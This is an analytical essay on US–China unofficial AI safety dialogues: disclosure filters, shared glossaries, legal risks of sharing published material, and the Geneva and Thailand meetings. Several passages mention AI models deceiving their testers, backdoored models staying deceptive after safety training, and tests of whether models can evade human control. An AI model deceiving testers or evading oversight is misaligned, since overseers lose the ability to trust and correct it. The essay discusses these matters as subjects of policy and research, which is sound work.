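In their 2023 guide, Guest and colleagues also suggested prohibiting participants from sharing technical specifics, favoring conceptual discussion, and perhaps excluding researchers who build the most advanced systems. They considered the danger modest, since researchers can publish discoveries they want to share and will be careful around foreigners about those they want to keep secret. Excluding those who build the most advanced systems would deprive the dialogue of the people who know most about how the newest systems fail.

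Guest and Williams worked out a more systematic filter, based on two things that governments might fear. The first is proliferation, by which they mean spreading knowledge of how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities. The second is capability disclosure. A researcher who explains the training method that made a model better at finding software flaws contributes to proliferation, but one who only mentions that the model can now break into a well-defended network discloses a capability without teaching anybody how to reproduce it.

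A well-meaning participant might reveal a result to build trust, or give it away while explaining why a laboratory has changed its research priorities. Guest and Williams count both as unintended disclosure if the participant's government would have objected. They worry that a rival could use the information to plan around a strength, exploit a weakness or act more boldly because it faces less uncertainty.

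Guest and Williams are much less certain whether disclosure would make companies and countries race faster. They cite two mathematical models of technology races. In one, more information about rivals makes the race more dangerous, while in the other it does so only when a small technical lead greatly improves the chance of winning. They therefore base their case mainly on national security.

They apply nearly the same test to each of seven themes. A topic is lower-risk if people can discuss it without revealing non-public information about technical details or what anyone's systems can do.

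| Theme | Examples of lower-risk topics | What raises the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' practices | Published safety frameworks; lessons from outside audits | Details that expose a model's design or training data |
| National regulation | Whether to have one AI regulator or several | Dangers seen in unreleased systems; secret government plans |
| International rules | New institutions; "red lines" that no developer should cross | Unpublished evidence about which dangers are closest |
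| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | Norms about which research to publish | How companies guard model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned |
| Safety risks | Published research on how accidents could happen | Faults seen in unreleased systems |
| Safety methods | Detecting abnormal behavior; making AI systems interact safely | Methods that also make models more useful |
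| Safety tests | How much access auditors need; tests of whether a model can evade human control | Tests of offensive abilities, such as helping to make bioweapons |

The distinction in the last row is less obvious than the others. Testers often use special prompts or extra training to bring out the ability they are testing for, so instructions for testing whether a model can help make a bioweapon are partly instructions for getting it to do so. A rival would gain less from an AI system that escapes the rival's own control. Guest and Williams concede that tests for loss of control might still help someone build better autonomous systems, whatever the purpose.

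They also urge caution about preventing misuse, because the two countries disagree about what counts as misuse. The Chinese government requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". An American who explains how to make a model refuse dangerous requests may therefore also help make models refuse political ones.

### Three questions put through the filter

Suppose an American asks a researcher at a Chinese company how the company's published risk framework determines that a model is too dangerous to release. That question is acceptable because the framework is public, but the natural follow-up, whether any of the company's models has reached that point, is not. Guest and Williams give the example of Anthropic's framework, which required stricter internal controls for more capable models. Outsiders couldn't see some of these controls, so an employee who mentioned that they were now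 in place would in effect announce that the models had become more capable.

Participants can reveal information even through the topics they emphasize. If one person keeps returning to AI-designed bioweapons, others may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that this person's laboratory has seen alarming results.

The American might next ask what the company has learned from running safety tests. The researcher could safely say that auditors need more access, or that testers should simulate a model's actions instead of letting it send real phishing emails, which is already published advice. A technique for bringing out a model's full ability to carry out cyberattacks would not be safe to share. Some lessons are harder to classify because they apply only to models above a certain level of ability, so sharing one implies that the laboratory has such a model. An organizer can ask people to describe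 methods and leave out results, but the speaker still has to notice in mid-conversation that a harmless-sounding lesson reveals something sensitive, and the American weapons scientist who offered Chinese colleagues an analogy noticed too late.

The testing question also shows that the filter doesn't match Chinese law. Guest and Williams would let participants share some unpublished insights about testing whether a model can evade human control, because a rival would have difficulty turning them into a weapon. A Chinese court would instead consider whether the matter bore on national security and interests and was not yet public. The employer might also regard the method as a trade secret. The filter mainly protects countries from each other, so someone worried about arrest or dismissal would be safer discussing only published material.

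Finally, the American asks whether the company's newest, unreleased model deceived its testers. This is the question from the Beijing workshop, and it fails on both counts because answering yes would disclose what the model can do, and a useful explanation would probably include technical details.

Answering that question could also do the most for safety. Laboratories in both countries train models in broadly similar ways, so a fault in one company's model may well appear in another's. An early warning would let the second company look for the fault before release. Published research is a poor substitute for such a warning. Guest and Williams recommend discussing a well-known experiment in which researchers deliberately trained language models to deceive, and the models remained deceptive after standard safety training. The result is useful, but participants can't learn from it whether a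 commercial model has started deceiving people without anyone intending it.

Guest and Williams acknowledge that discussions of risks and red lines might be more productive with unpublished evidence. They leave out of scope the question of how much safety is worth giving up to avoid a leak. This is reasonable in a short guide, since governments and companies would answer differently, but it means organizers can use the filter only to identify risky questions, not to decide which are worth the risk. An organizer who follows it strictly will always drop the question about deception.

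There may be a partial way around this filter, because it allows discussion of public results even when the model itself is not public. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). After that, anyone at a dialogue could discuss the announcement. Organizers could ask companies to publish a short account of a fault before a meeting so that their researchers could safely discuss it.

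### Choosing topics from published documents

Organizers can also take their agenda from what governments and companies have already put in writing. Nobody then has to explain why they raised a topic, and the choice reveals little about anyone's laboratory. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for such topics in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws and company papers.

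Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy they discussed. Two authors then separately rated how much the countries overlapped on each subject and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that most of the material agreed, "moderate" that there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" that the two sides mostly differed. The researchers did not calculate how often coders agreed, so readers must partly trust their judgment.

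They found strong overlap on two risks, unreliable systems and users' lack of information about how systems work. Overlap was also strong on using AI to improve safety and on consulting a range of interested groups. It was moderate on most of the subjects that worry safety researchers, including dangerous capabilities, safety tests and outside audits. It was weak on privacy, liability, risk assessments and the disclosure of information about AI systems.

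The two countries' approaches can differ greatly even where the rating is "moderate". Both countries' documents mention chemical hazards. In American documents, the question is whether AI makes it easier to build a weapon than an internet search does. A state-linked Chinese institute tested models for hazardous-chemical content under "content security", a category that also includes gambling and pornography. An American and a Chinese expert could therefore agree that models need testing for chemical risks but have quite different tests in mind.

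Siddiqui and colleagues would leave national-security testing to governments, product reliability to standards bodies and the labeling of AI-generated content to industry groups. For Track II talks, they suggest two subjects: new approaches to regulation, such as registering powerful models, and the use of AI to make other AI safer. They name the International Dialogues on AI Safety as a suitable place to discuss using AI for safety. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs those dialogues, so the paper partly reflects an organizer's view.

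The American half of the evidence is dated. It relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, before the paper came out. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that American policy has been more continuous than the change of president suggests. They also concede that dialogue is not necessarily most valuable where there is common ground. For example, Guest and Williams consider risk assessments among the safer things to discuss, yet the two countries' documents have little in common on the subject. A meeting about risk assessments might teach participants a good deal even if it produced no joint text.

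An earlier comparison, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), included joint statements such as the Bletchley Declaration, which both countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI summit. Siddiqui and colleagues excluded international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Domestic documents are probably the better guide for a cautious participant, because officials at home may later ask why a subject came up.

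### When rivals do research together

Working together on research is riskier than talking about it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers four dangers. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper assesses these dangers in four research areas by reasoning through examples, without an experiment or survey, and doesn't try to measure the benefits.

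They judge two areas easier than the others. One is verification, or checking a claim someone has already made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The inspector can learn whether the claim is true without learning much else. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Verification still has risks, since an inspector at a data center may see how its owners protect it.

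The other is writing shared protocols, such as a common definition of an "AI incident" or standards for protecting model weights. Experts can mostly do this by organizing what everyone already knows, much as the nuclear glossary did. The main danger is political, because governments and companies sometimes use standards to favor their own products.

Bucknall and colleagues consider shared infrastructure and safety tests harder cases. Like Guest and Williams, they single out techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Their example is the instruction "think step by step", which testers found useful but which also makes models better at many tasks. They still support cooperation on tests of less sensitive behavior, such as whether a model produces false or biased statements.

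Later writers have been less careful about that ranking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of an international meeting of scientists, cites Bucknall and colleagues in support of cooperation on "certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards, and risk evaluations". The citation is defensible, because Bucknall and colleagues did not want rivals to avoid evaluations altogether. But an organizer who read only the Singapore document would not learn that they had put evaluations in the harder group.

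### Guidance from 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold official talks on AI, and much of the new advice that year was for governments. Some of it is more precise than the 2024 guide about which parts of safety testing to share. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) proposes that the two sides compare how they organize red teams, the people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Singer advises against sharing the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or the specialist knowledge they feed into models in fields such as biology.

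MacCarthy and Schonander propose a short list of technical risks for the talks, including cyberattacks, weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. They would leave out three subjects: American export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to restrict open-source AI. They exclude these because raising them would turn an exchange between experts into a bargaining session, even though people can discuss all three from public documents without leaking anything. Organizers of unofficial talks could use the same test, since a participant who appears to be bargaining over export controls is easier to accuse of conducting foreign policy without permission.

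Two other proposals also favor a narrow agenda. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also from IAPS, recommends regular official meetings modeled partly on the two militaries' long-running talks about safety at sea. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests starting with a working group on one or two subjects.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, also for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2026) comes closest to identifying where the question about the unreleased model could be discussed. Sheehan wants limited sharing of information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities, through official talks for sensitive subjects and Track II for less sensitive ones. Officials can authorize a disclosure, so the researcher doesn't have to guess what the government would allow. But the companies hold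 most of the results and would still have to agree.

Chinese officials also have reason to be careful about what they authorize. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, July 2026) reported that former American officials were recommending the talks as a source of insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may win support in Washington, but Chinese secrecy officers are supposed to prevent almost exactly that kind of disclosure.

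## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and its use of published definitions

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing goes further than either guide in working from published documents. Its participants have spent years comparing what their governments have already published. They have good reason to be careful because they discuss AI in national security, including autonomous weapons and nuclear command.

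### Who takes part, who pays and what stays private

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, traces the dialogue to a session on AI at a conference Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. Brookings staff then proposed regular talks to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired the center, and the first round took place in Beijing that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the project at Brookings, worried about talk in both capitals of an AI arms race, and thought the two countries could end up in a conflict neither wanted if they built military AI without any way to explain their intentions. Xiao and Meserole gave these accounts at a webinar in January 2025, where every speaker was a participant, a funder or an organizer. The transcript, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), is the most detailed account of how the meetings work.

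John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, helped lead the early rounds. Colin Kahl, who ran the Pentagon's policy office from 2021 to 2023, later headed the American delegation. On the Chinese side, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) lists 14 people in a working group on terminology. Two are professors at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and two are retired senior colonels.

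The organizers call this a Track II dialogue, and nobody in it speaks for a government. But a serving professor at a military university is not simply a private citizen and almost certainly needs permission to attend, so Chinese authorities have probably approved the dialogue, or at least decided to tolerate it.

The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, Australian mining businessman Andrew Forrest's charity, have paid for the meetings. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center, and Kahl wrote in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (Brookings, April 2024) that the teams had met "in neutral countries". That description is loose, since the first round was in Beijing and several others were in Munich, Germany, a US ally. The teams met online during the pandemic and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. The meetings have grown, with more than 40 people attending in Munich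 in February 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (2026).

At first the organizers kept the findings secret as well as the remarks. Fu and Allen (2020) disclosed in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* that both sides had agreed to keep the first three rounds confidential until its publication, about 14 months after the first meeting. Meserole thinks this confidentiality reduced the pressure on participants and helped them trust each other, as did dinners and conversations between sessions. Hass and Kahl say discretion also helped the two governments gain enough confidence to talk to each other directly.

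When the organizers did publish, they used separate essays by Fu and Allen, printed one after the other, rather than a joint text. Each could report what the group had agreed without defending the other's wording, and could add points the other would not have signed. Members of the two delegations later used the same format in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Sisson wrote an American part, and Xiao used a Chinese part to criticize Washington's export controls and its talk of "winning the AI race". A joint statement would probably have left out that criticism, and American readers would have learned less about how the policy looks from Beijing.

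### What the participants agreed

According to Allen's essay, both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the principles of distinction (attack only military targets) and proportionality (do not cause excessive harm to civilians). They also agreed that these weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that the two sides should keep talking. Fu and Allen both supported official talks too, but Allen added that the shared points reflected the experts' views and not necessarily their governments'.

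The participants gave up little by agreeing to these points, because both governments already accepted the laws of war and the word "appropriate" lets each side decide how much oversight is enough. The essays were more informative about proposals the two sides had not agreed on. Fu reported, for example, that the Chinese experts wanted to grade weapons on five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated.

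In 2024, Hass and Kahl announced a more definite agreement that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and bear responsibility for it. This still leaves many questions unsettled. For example, an AI system could analyze radar data and wrongly warn a president that missiles will land in eight minutes. The president would still make the final decision, but would base it on a warning that nobody has time to check. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. In a chapter of Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, he suggests going through nuclear decision-making step by step to identify where AI would be too dangerous.

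### How the teams built the glossary

Both teams noticed early that they were using the same words to mean different things. Xiao initially had a joint glossary in mind and was encouraged that the five official nuclear powers had managed to agree on one for nuclear terms. The teams ended up with something easier to produce and less risky to sign.

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams first chose a list of terms. Each team then looked for definitions published by its own government, armed forces or standards bodies, and the two teams compared the results and discussed why they differed. At the ninth round, in Munich on February 18, 2024, they went through six terms: weapons systems, autonomous weapons systems, unmanned systems, lethality, human-machine interaction, and "autonomy and automation". Hass and Kahl stress that the teams were not looking for the lowest common denominator. Each team published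 its half of the work that August.

This procedure didn't require anyone to make a concession. A Chinese participant could read out a definition from a Chinese standard without endorsing the American one, and an American could ask what it meant without asking for anything secret. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, said at the Brookings webinar that discussing terms gave the two sides a way to engage when more substantive talks had become difficult.

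Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) criticizes the dialogue for still not having produced a mutually agreed glossary. This is true, and it matters for writing a treaty, which needs one definition. But the teams had largely given up that goal by Munich. Forrest's description of the result as a "common glossary" is misleading. Neither team published a commentary on the disagreements between their two documents, so readers have to compare the documents to find them.

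The American experts say in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) that none of their definitions is official and that government policy will supersede them. They used government sources only "where possible and appropriate". The American and Chinese halves of the glossary both draw on scholars and textbooks too, and in places the experts supplied their own wording. All of this material is still public, but some of it reflects experts' views rather than government decisions.

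### One term in both languages

"Autonomous weapons systems" translates easily into Chinese as *zizhu wuqi xitong* (自主武器系统). The difficulty comes from what each government has written about these systems.

The American experts took their definition from a Pentagon directive, which counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator can override. The Pentagon issued the directive in January 2023, when Kahl ran the office responsible for it, so he presumably knows much more about how it works in practice than is in the text. Quoting the text let the American team explain the policy without drawing on that knowledge.

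The Chinese experts offered no equally general definition. They relied on a working paper that China submitted to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2022, which divides such weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five features:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- Humans have no control over it during the entire mission.
- Nobody can stop it after activation.
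- It kills regardless of conditions or targets.
- It learns and extends its own functions beyond what humans can predict.

Suppose a drone searches an area for tanks, picks one and attacks it, while an operator watches and can call it back. It is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The Chinese paper's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon excludes it because the operator can stop it. Under that paper, it could be acceptable if it stays under human control and complies with the laws of war.

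If a Chinese diplomat proposed banning unacceptable autonomous weapons, the ban would cover weapons that nobody can stop and that kill indiscriminately, which few generals would want. An American who had read only the Pentagon's definition might think that China was offering to give up drones. The Pentagon's directive allows it to field autonomous weapons, provided that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a Chinese reader could wrongly assume that the Americans want to restrict everything their definition covers.

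Clearing up that misunderstanding justifies a meeting. But the comparison can't show whether either country has built the drone, how often operators override it, or whether the PLA uses the UN paper's categories when it buys weapons. The teams were comparing a paper that diplomats submitted for a negotiation with a directive that governs the Pentagon's own programs. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Hoover Institution fellow who designs war games for the dialogue, said at the webinar that the United States had published its policies on military AI while "we're still waiting" for comparable Chinese ones. When a journalist asked how the two militaries' approaches differed, Schneider answered that nobody on the panel could speak directly for either military.

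The method works less well when neither government has defined a term. For "meaningful human control", the Americans used a definition by two scholars, and the Chinese team wrote that this was "not an official military term" before giving its own understanding. The Chinese version is in some ways stricter, since it requires humans to confirm critical steps, including the moment before a strike, but a reader can't tell whether the PLA would accept it. The Chinese team's definition of transparency adds that transparency must not harm national interests, which may limit how transparent the two countries will be with each other about military AI.

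### From weapons to loss of control

The teams turned to AI risk in 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), they proposed 20 terms at the twelfth round in Munich, and each side then defined nine. Governments have published much less on these subjects, so the experts had to write more of the definitions themselves, and the results can be idiosyncratic. The American team counts an event as an existential risk if it would permanently harm a fifth of the world's population, or make half of global infrastructure or livable environment unusable at once. Many writers reserve the term for human extinction or something close to it.

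The American definition of "loss of control" covers cases in which humans can't direct or oversee an AI system, for reasons that include its capacity for deception. This is the closest the glossary comes to the question from the Beijing workshop. The Chinese researcher could safely discuss whether deception belongs in the definition, but still couldn't safely discuss whether the company's own model had deceived anyone. The term was difficult enough that the teams returned to it in Dubai in November 2025 and in Munich in February 2026.

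Participants have tried to get closer to practice in two other ways. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on particular subjects, including how AI systems fail. Meserole considers these among the most useful things the dialogue produced. If either side thinks the other's developers don't understand the dangers, it has a reason to cut corners to keep up. The memos showed each team that the other understood the technology. The organizers have not published them, so outsiders must rely on Meserole's account. Experts who understand a danger may also have little influence over the engineers who build the weapons.

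The dialogue's other method is to discuss invented scenarios. Schneider wrote scenarios about an accident in a country that could be either China or the United States. Even the first ones included AI and nuclear weapons, and participants were willing to discuss them. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese have played on the same team. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that one exercise in Dubai concerned AI systems that behave inconsistently.

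Discussing a scenario gives a participant some protection. The researcher from the workshop could explain what an imaginary laboratory should check first if its model started deceiving testers, and draw on real experience without admitting to it. Suspiciously specific advice would offer little protection, though. The two delegations have also taken turns choosing scenarios, and Schneider says the choices showed what each side considered most dangerous. Schneider sees this as one of the benefits, while Guest and Williams worry about this kind of inference.

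### Is published material legally safe?

Sharing published definitions carries almost no export-control risk for the American participants. The Commerce Department's export rules do not apply to published information, meaning unclassified technology or software that is available to the public, such as in journals, libraries or on public websites, and that people may freely pass on. This matters to the Brookings team because the department put the National University of Defense Technology on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2015. An American generally needs a license to give the university anything the export rules cover, but does not need one to show its professors a directive from the Pentagon's website.

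The exemption covers only what is in the published document, and mentioning an unpublished detail in a closed meeting does not publish it. Separate State Department rules require approval for helping foreigners design or use weapons, even if all the information involved is public. Comparing definitions falls well short of such help, but advising a Chinese engineer on how to build a weapon that met one of them might require approval. Former officials such as Kahl also have to remember that classified information remains classified after it leaks.

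American officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something new. In practice this mainly restricts people who work for the government or hold security clearances. Private individuals have much better protection, partly because of the case of Edmund Heine, a former car executive. Before the United States entered the Second World War, Heine compiled reports on American aviation for a German company, largely from magazines, newspapers and other open sources. In 1945 a federal appeals court threw out his espionage conviction because the information had been lawfully available to anyone, but it upheld his conviction for failing to register as a foreign agent.

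Chinese law offers no comparable certainty. The Counter-Espionage Law's clause on material "related to national security or interests" has no exemption for published material. The Supreme People's Court's definition of intelligence covers both unpublished matters and those that, under the relevant rules, *should not* be public, so a document that someone published by mistake could still count. However, 2014 rules on designating state secrets barred officials from classifying anything already lawfully published, so a participant who quotes a current national standard or a Chinese paper on the UN's website should face little legal risk.

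Compiling is riskier because harmless pieces of information can add up to a state secret under Article 36 of the 2024 State Secrets Law. The article requires the authorities to guard against leaks that arise when people gather and link data, and it refers to data that become state secrets once combined. It is mainly about how institutions manage their data, and it does not make every compilation by a scholar a crime. The Ministry of State Security has also warned the public that foreign intelligence agencies piece secrets together from open sources.

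China has imprisoned a few people, or detained them for months, over material that was more or less open. Rebiya Kadeer, a prominent Uyghur businesswoman, received an eight-year prison sentence in 2000 after sending local newspapers to her husband in the United States. Song Yongyi, a librarian at an American college, spent nearly six months in detention in 1999 and 2000 after collecting old newspapers and pamphlets from the Cultural Revolution. The American geologist Xue Feng was sentenced to eight years in 2010 over the purchase of an oil-industry database that officials classified only afterwards, according to the defense.

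The three cases show that prior publication is not a reliable defense, though none of them resembles a meeting with Tsinghua's backing. The first two are old, and the authorities had political reasons to target Kadeer. In 2023, Chinese authorities restricted foreign access to several commercial databases, reportedly in part because American think tanks had used open Chinese records to study subjects such as military technology.

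The glossary avoids most of this danger because Chinese experts gather the Chinese sources and American experts gather the American ones, so no foreigner has to collect anything in China. The experts also compile only definitions, which contain no information about particular military units, suppliers or sites. A table of PLA purchases of autonomous drones might also draw entirely on public sources, but it would be much riskier to bring to Munich.

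Organizers should keep the difference in mind as the talks become more practical. In October 2026, Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings' China center, suggested that the two governments begin with "selective sharing" about AI incidents, including discussions of publicly available information (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). This would be about as safe for Americans as the glossary. A Chinese scholar who compiled news reports into an account of a domestic AI failure for a foreign audience would take a larger risk, unless officials had agreed to it first.

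### Deniability and the skeptics

Governments have reason to tolerate such talks because the talks don't commit them to anything. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the dialogue, said in July 2026 in a podcast with Hass, Brookings' *From Geneva*, that people could explore ideas in Track II while governments kept "total deniability" about the outcome. Officials can adopt some of the ideas or walk away, as they can with the reports of UN expert groups.

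Deniability protects governments better than it protects participants. It usefully makes officials less likely to object to a meeting, but it also lets a government disown the participants along with their results. The Bush administration's refusal to call the laboratory exchange "mutually beneficial" shows how being disowned feels to the other side.

Edelman also said that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Meserole and Xiao both said that the participants had come to trust each other, but they were probably talking about something different, since a few dozen experts who have met for years can trust one another while their governments do not. Published definitions suit this situation well because nobody has to take a colleague's word for what a directive says.

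Tsinghua's organizers make similarly modest claims. The introduction to a May podcast, Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), acknowledges "insufficient mutual trust" and suggests that keeping a channel open may itself reduce risk. Xiao, the host, included a segment on whether Track II is "merely talking" and another on what companies could contribute from first-hand experience. One guest came from Alibaba's research institute. A dialogue built on official documents lacks company experience most of all, and that experience is also the hardest to share safely. In the June report, Sun advises the two countries to build on the principles they already share on military matters and not to rush into substantive military talks, because mutual transparency about nuclear weapons will be hard to achieve in the near term.

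Hass told Edelman that people inside and outside government doubted that private experts could achieve much. Edelman conceded that these experts are not the government and can't claim better access than official negotiators. But in Edelman's experience, officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every issue, and depend on outsiders to work out ideas in advance. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks Track II is useless, but it is hard to test. Supporters can claim some credit for the dialogue when a government adopts an idea, and can otherwise say that it was only meant to supply ideas.

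The organizers' best evidence is the nuclear principle. In November 2024, seven months after Hass and Kahl published it, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl told the webinar that the participants were proud of this, and Forrest went further and credited the glossary. Forrest's claim is weak, since the experts had reached their agreement before the glossary came out. The US government also didn't need persuading, because the Pentagon had publicly committed itself to keeping a human "in the loop" in 2022. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement in 2024, not the policy, which each side already favored for its own reasons.

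The dialogue may still have helped by showing American officials that well-connected Chinese experts would accept the principle in writing. That would be a small contribution, and outsiders can't confirm it without testimony from the officials who prepared the summit.

Other evidence supports the skeptics. Experts from both countries had long agreed that AI weapons need human oversight, but both governments later stayed out of an international declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China's defense ministry said in March 2026 that all such weapons must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). But its spokesman was answering a question about the Pentagon's demands on American AI companies, so the remark was at least partly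 a criticism of a rival. Xiao admitted at the webinar that US–China tension had limited the dialogue's progress and that each new round of sanctions made talking harder.

Experts can keep working on the next idea in the meantime. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026, members of a US–China dialogue urged both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves them minutes to decide whether the other side has attacked. Experts can describe such a danger entirely from public sources, but only officials can promise to answer the other side's call. Chan made a similar point about official talks, arguing that a "green light from the top" matters on the Chinese side.

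## Unofficial meetings that governments knew about: Geneva in 2023 and Thailand in 2024

Organizers can get some of the protection of official approval by telling governments about a meeting in advance, without asking officials to run it. Two sets of talks worked this way. In Geneva in 2023, AI companies met Chinese academics after officials in three countries had heard about the plan. In Thailand in May 2024, retired American officials and other experts discussed military AI with Chinese counterparts after the American team visited the Pentagon. Most public information about these talks comes from participants who spoke to reporters, usually anonymously.

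### Geneva

The *Financial Times* revealed the Geneva talks in January 2024, citing several people who knew about them. The Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore* covered that report in *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which describes two meetings, in July and October 2023. Scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, which all develop large language models, met representatives of Tsinghua University and other Chinese state institutions. Cohere is Canadian, although most of the coverage calls all three companies American.

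Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that the Shaikh Group, a mediation body that specializes in conflict regions such as the Middle East, led the talks. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the companies set up the channel themselves. The difference matters politically because a company can more easily defend accepting a mediator's invitation than opening its own channel to Chinese state institutions. A mediator also gave the Chinese participants a host that was neither an American company nor a government.

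China's best-known AI companies, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, did not attend, according to Asia Business Daily. DailyAI reports that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part. The briefing meant DeepMind could learn something about the talks without having to defend attending them.

Participants discussed the risks of AI and how to encourage investment in safety research. They also compared views on policy proposals connected with the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023 and Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. One source said that international standards would be impossible without agreement among "this group of actors", and that others would be easier to bring in afterwards.

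Neither newspaper reports any rule against discussing particular topics, so outsiders can't tell whether the organizers excluded chips, military uses or unreleased models. The guest list probably had some of the same effect as such a rule, because nobody from the largest developers was there to answer an American's questions about a Chinese company's unpublished safety tests. This protection was incomplete, since Tsinghua's own researchers train language models and have close ties to start-ups.

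In Geneva, developers' expertise also seems to have been available mainly on the Western side. The Western companies sent people who might know how their newest models failed, while the Chinese participants came mostly from universities and state institutes. An American who described a fault could not expect a comparable account in return. A Carnegie Endowment commentary from May 2026 urges the US government to use developers' expertise in talks with China, while remembering that the companies have interests of their own.

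An unnamed participant said that the organizers had briefed officials from the White House and the British and Chinese governments before the meetings. This made it hard for the Biden administration to accuse the companies of secret private diplomacy, because it had known about the meetings and allowed them to go ahead. But the officials promised very little by not objecting, and the White House could not speak for Congress or the next president.

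Advance notice made it harder for officials to treat the Chinese participants' trip as a hidden contact. How much harder depends on which officials knew, because a foreign ministry that has heard about a meeting can't necessarily stop state security officers from asking about it. When the *Financial Times* asked for comment, the Chinese embassy in London said that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance and develop standards "based on broad consensus". The embassy did not disown the talks, and that may have been as much public support as the participants could expect.

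The press still treated the meetings as a secret. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024) calls them "clandestine diplomatic talks" and a display of collaboration between Chinese and American tech companies. The headline in Il Sole 24 Ore also lists Chinese companies among the participants, although the article mentions only Tsinghua and state institutions. Three governments had been told about the talks but the public had not, so readers learned of them as a secret and sometimes got the participants wrong. The organizers might have done better to publish a few lines about who had met and why as soon as the October meeting ended.

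### Who met in Thailand

The participants in the Thailand meeting had more control over how the news came out. In May 2024, before leaving for Asia, two Americans spoke to DefenseScoop, a publication that covers military technology, for its article *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. They were Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who asked not to be named. They asked DefenseScoop to hold the story until the meeting was over to "protect the process", and offered to say more afterwards.

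The delay was meant to protect the meeting. If the story had appeared a week earlier, a politician in Washington could have demanded that the Americans stay home, or a ministry in Beijing could have withdrawn permission to travel. Participants might also have spent the meeting worrying about the article. The story was calmer than the coverage of Geneva, though DefenseScoop's specialist readership may explain that as much as the timing does.

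DefenseScoop does not name the hosts, but they were almost certainly INHR, an organization with an office in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Their *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* reports that a working group from their joint dialogue met in Thailand in May 2024 to discuss AI and biotechnology. DefenseScoop's sources had said their next subject would be AI and biological and chemical weapons.

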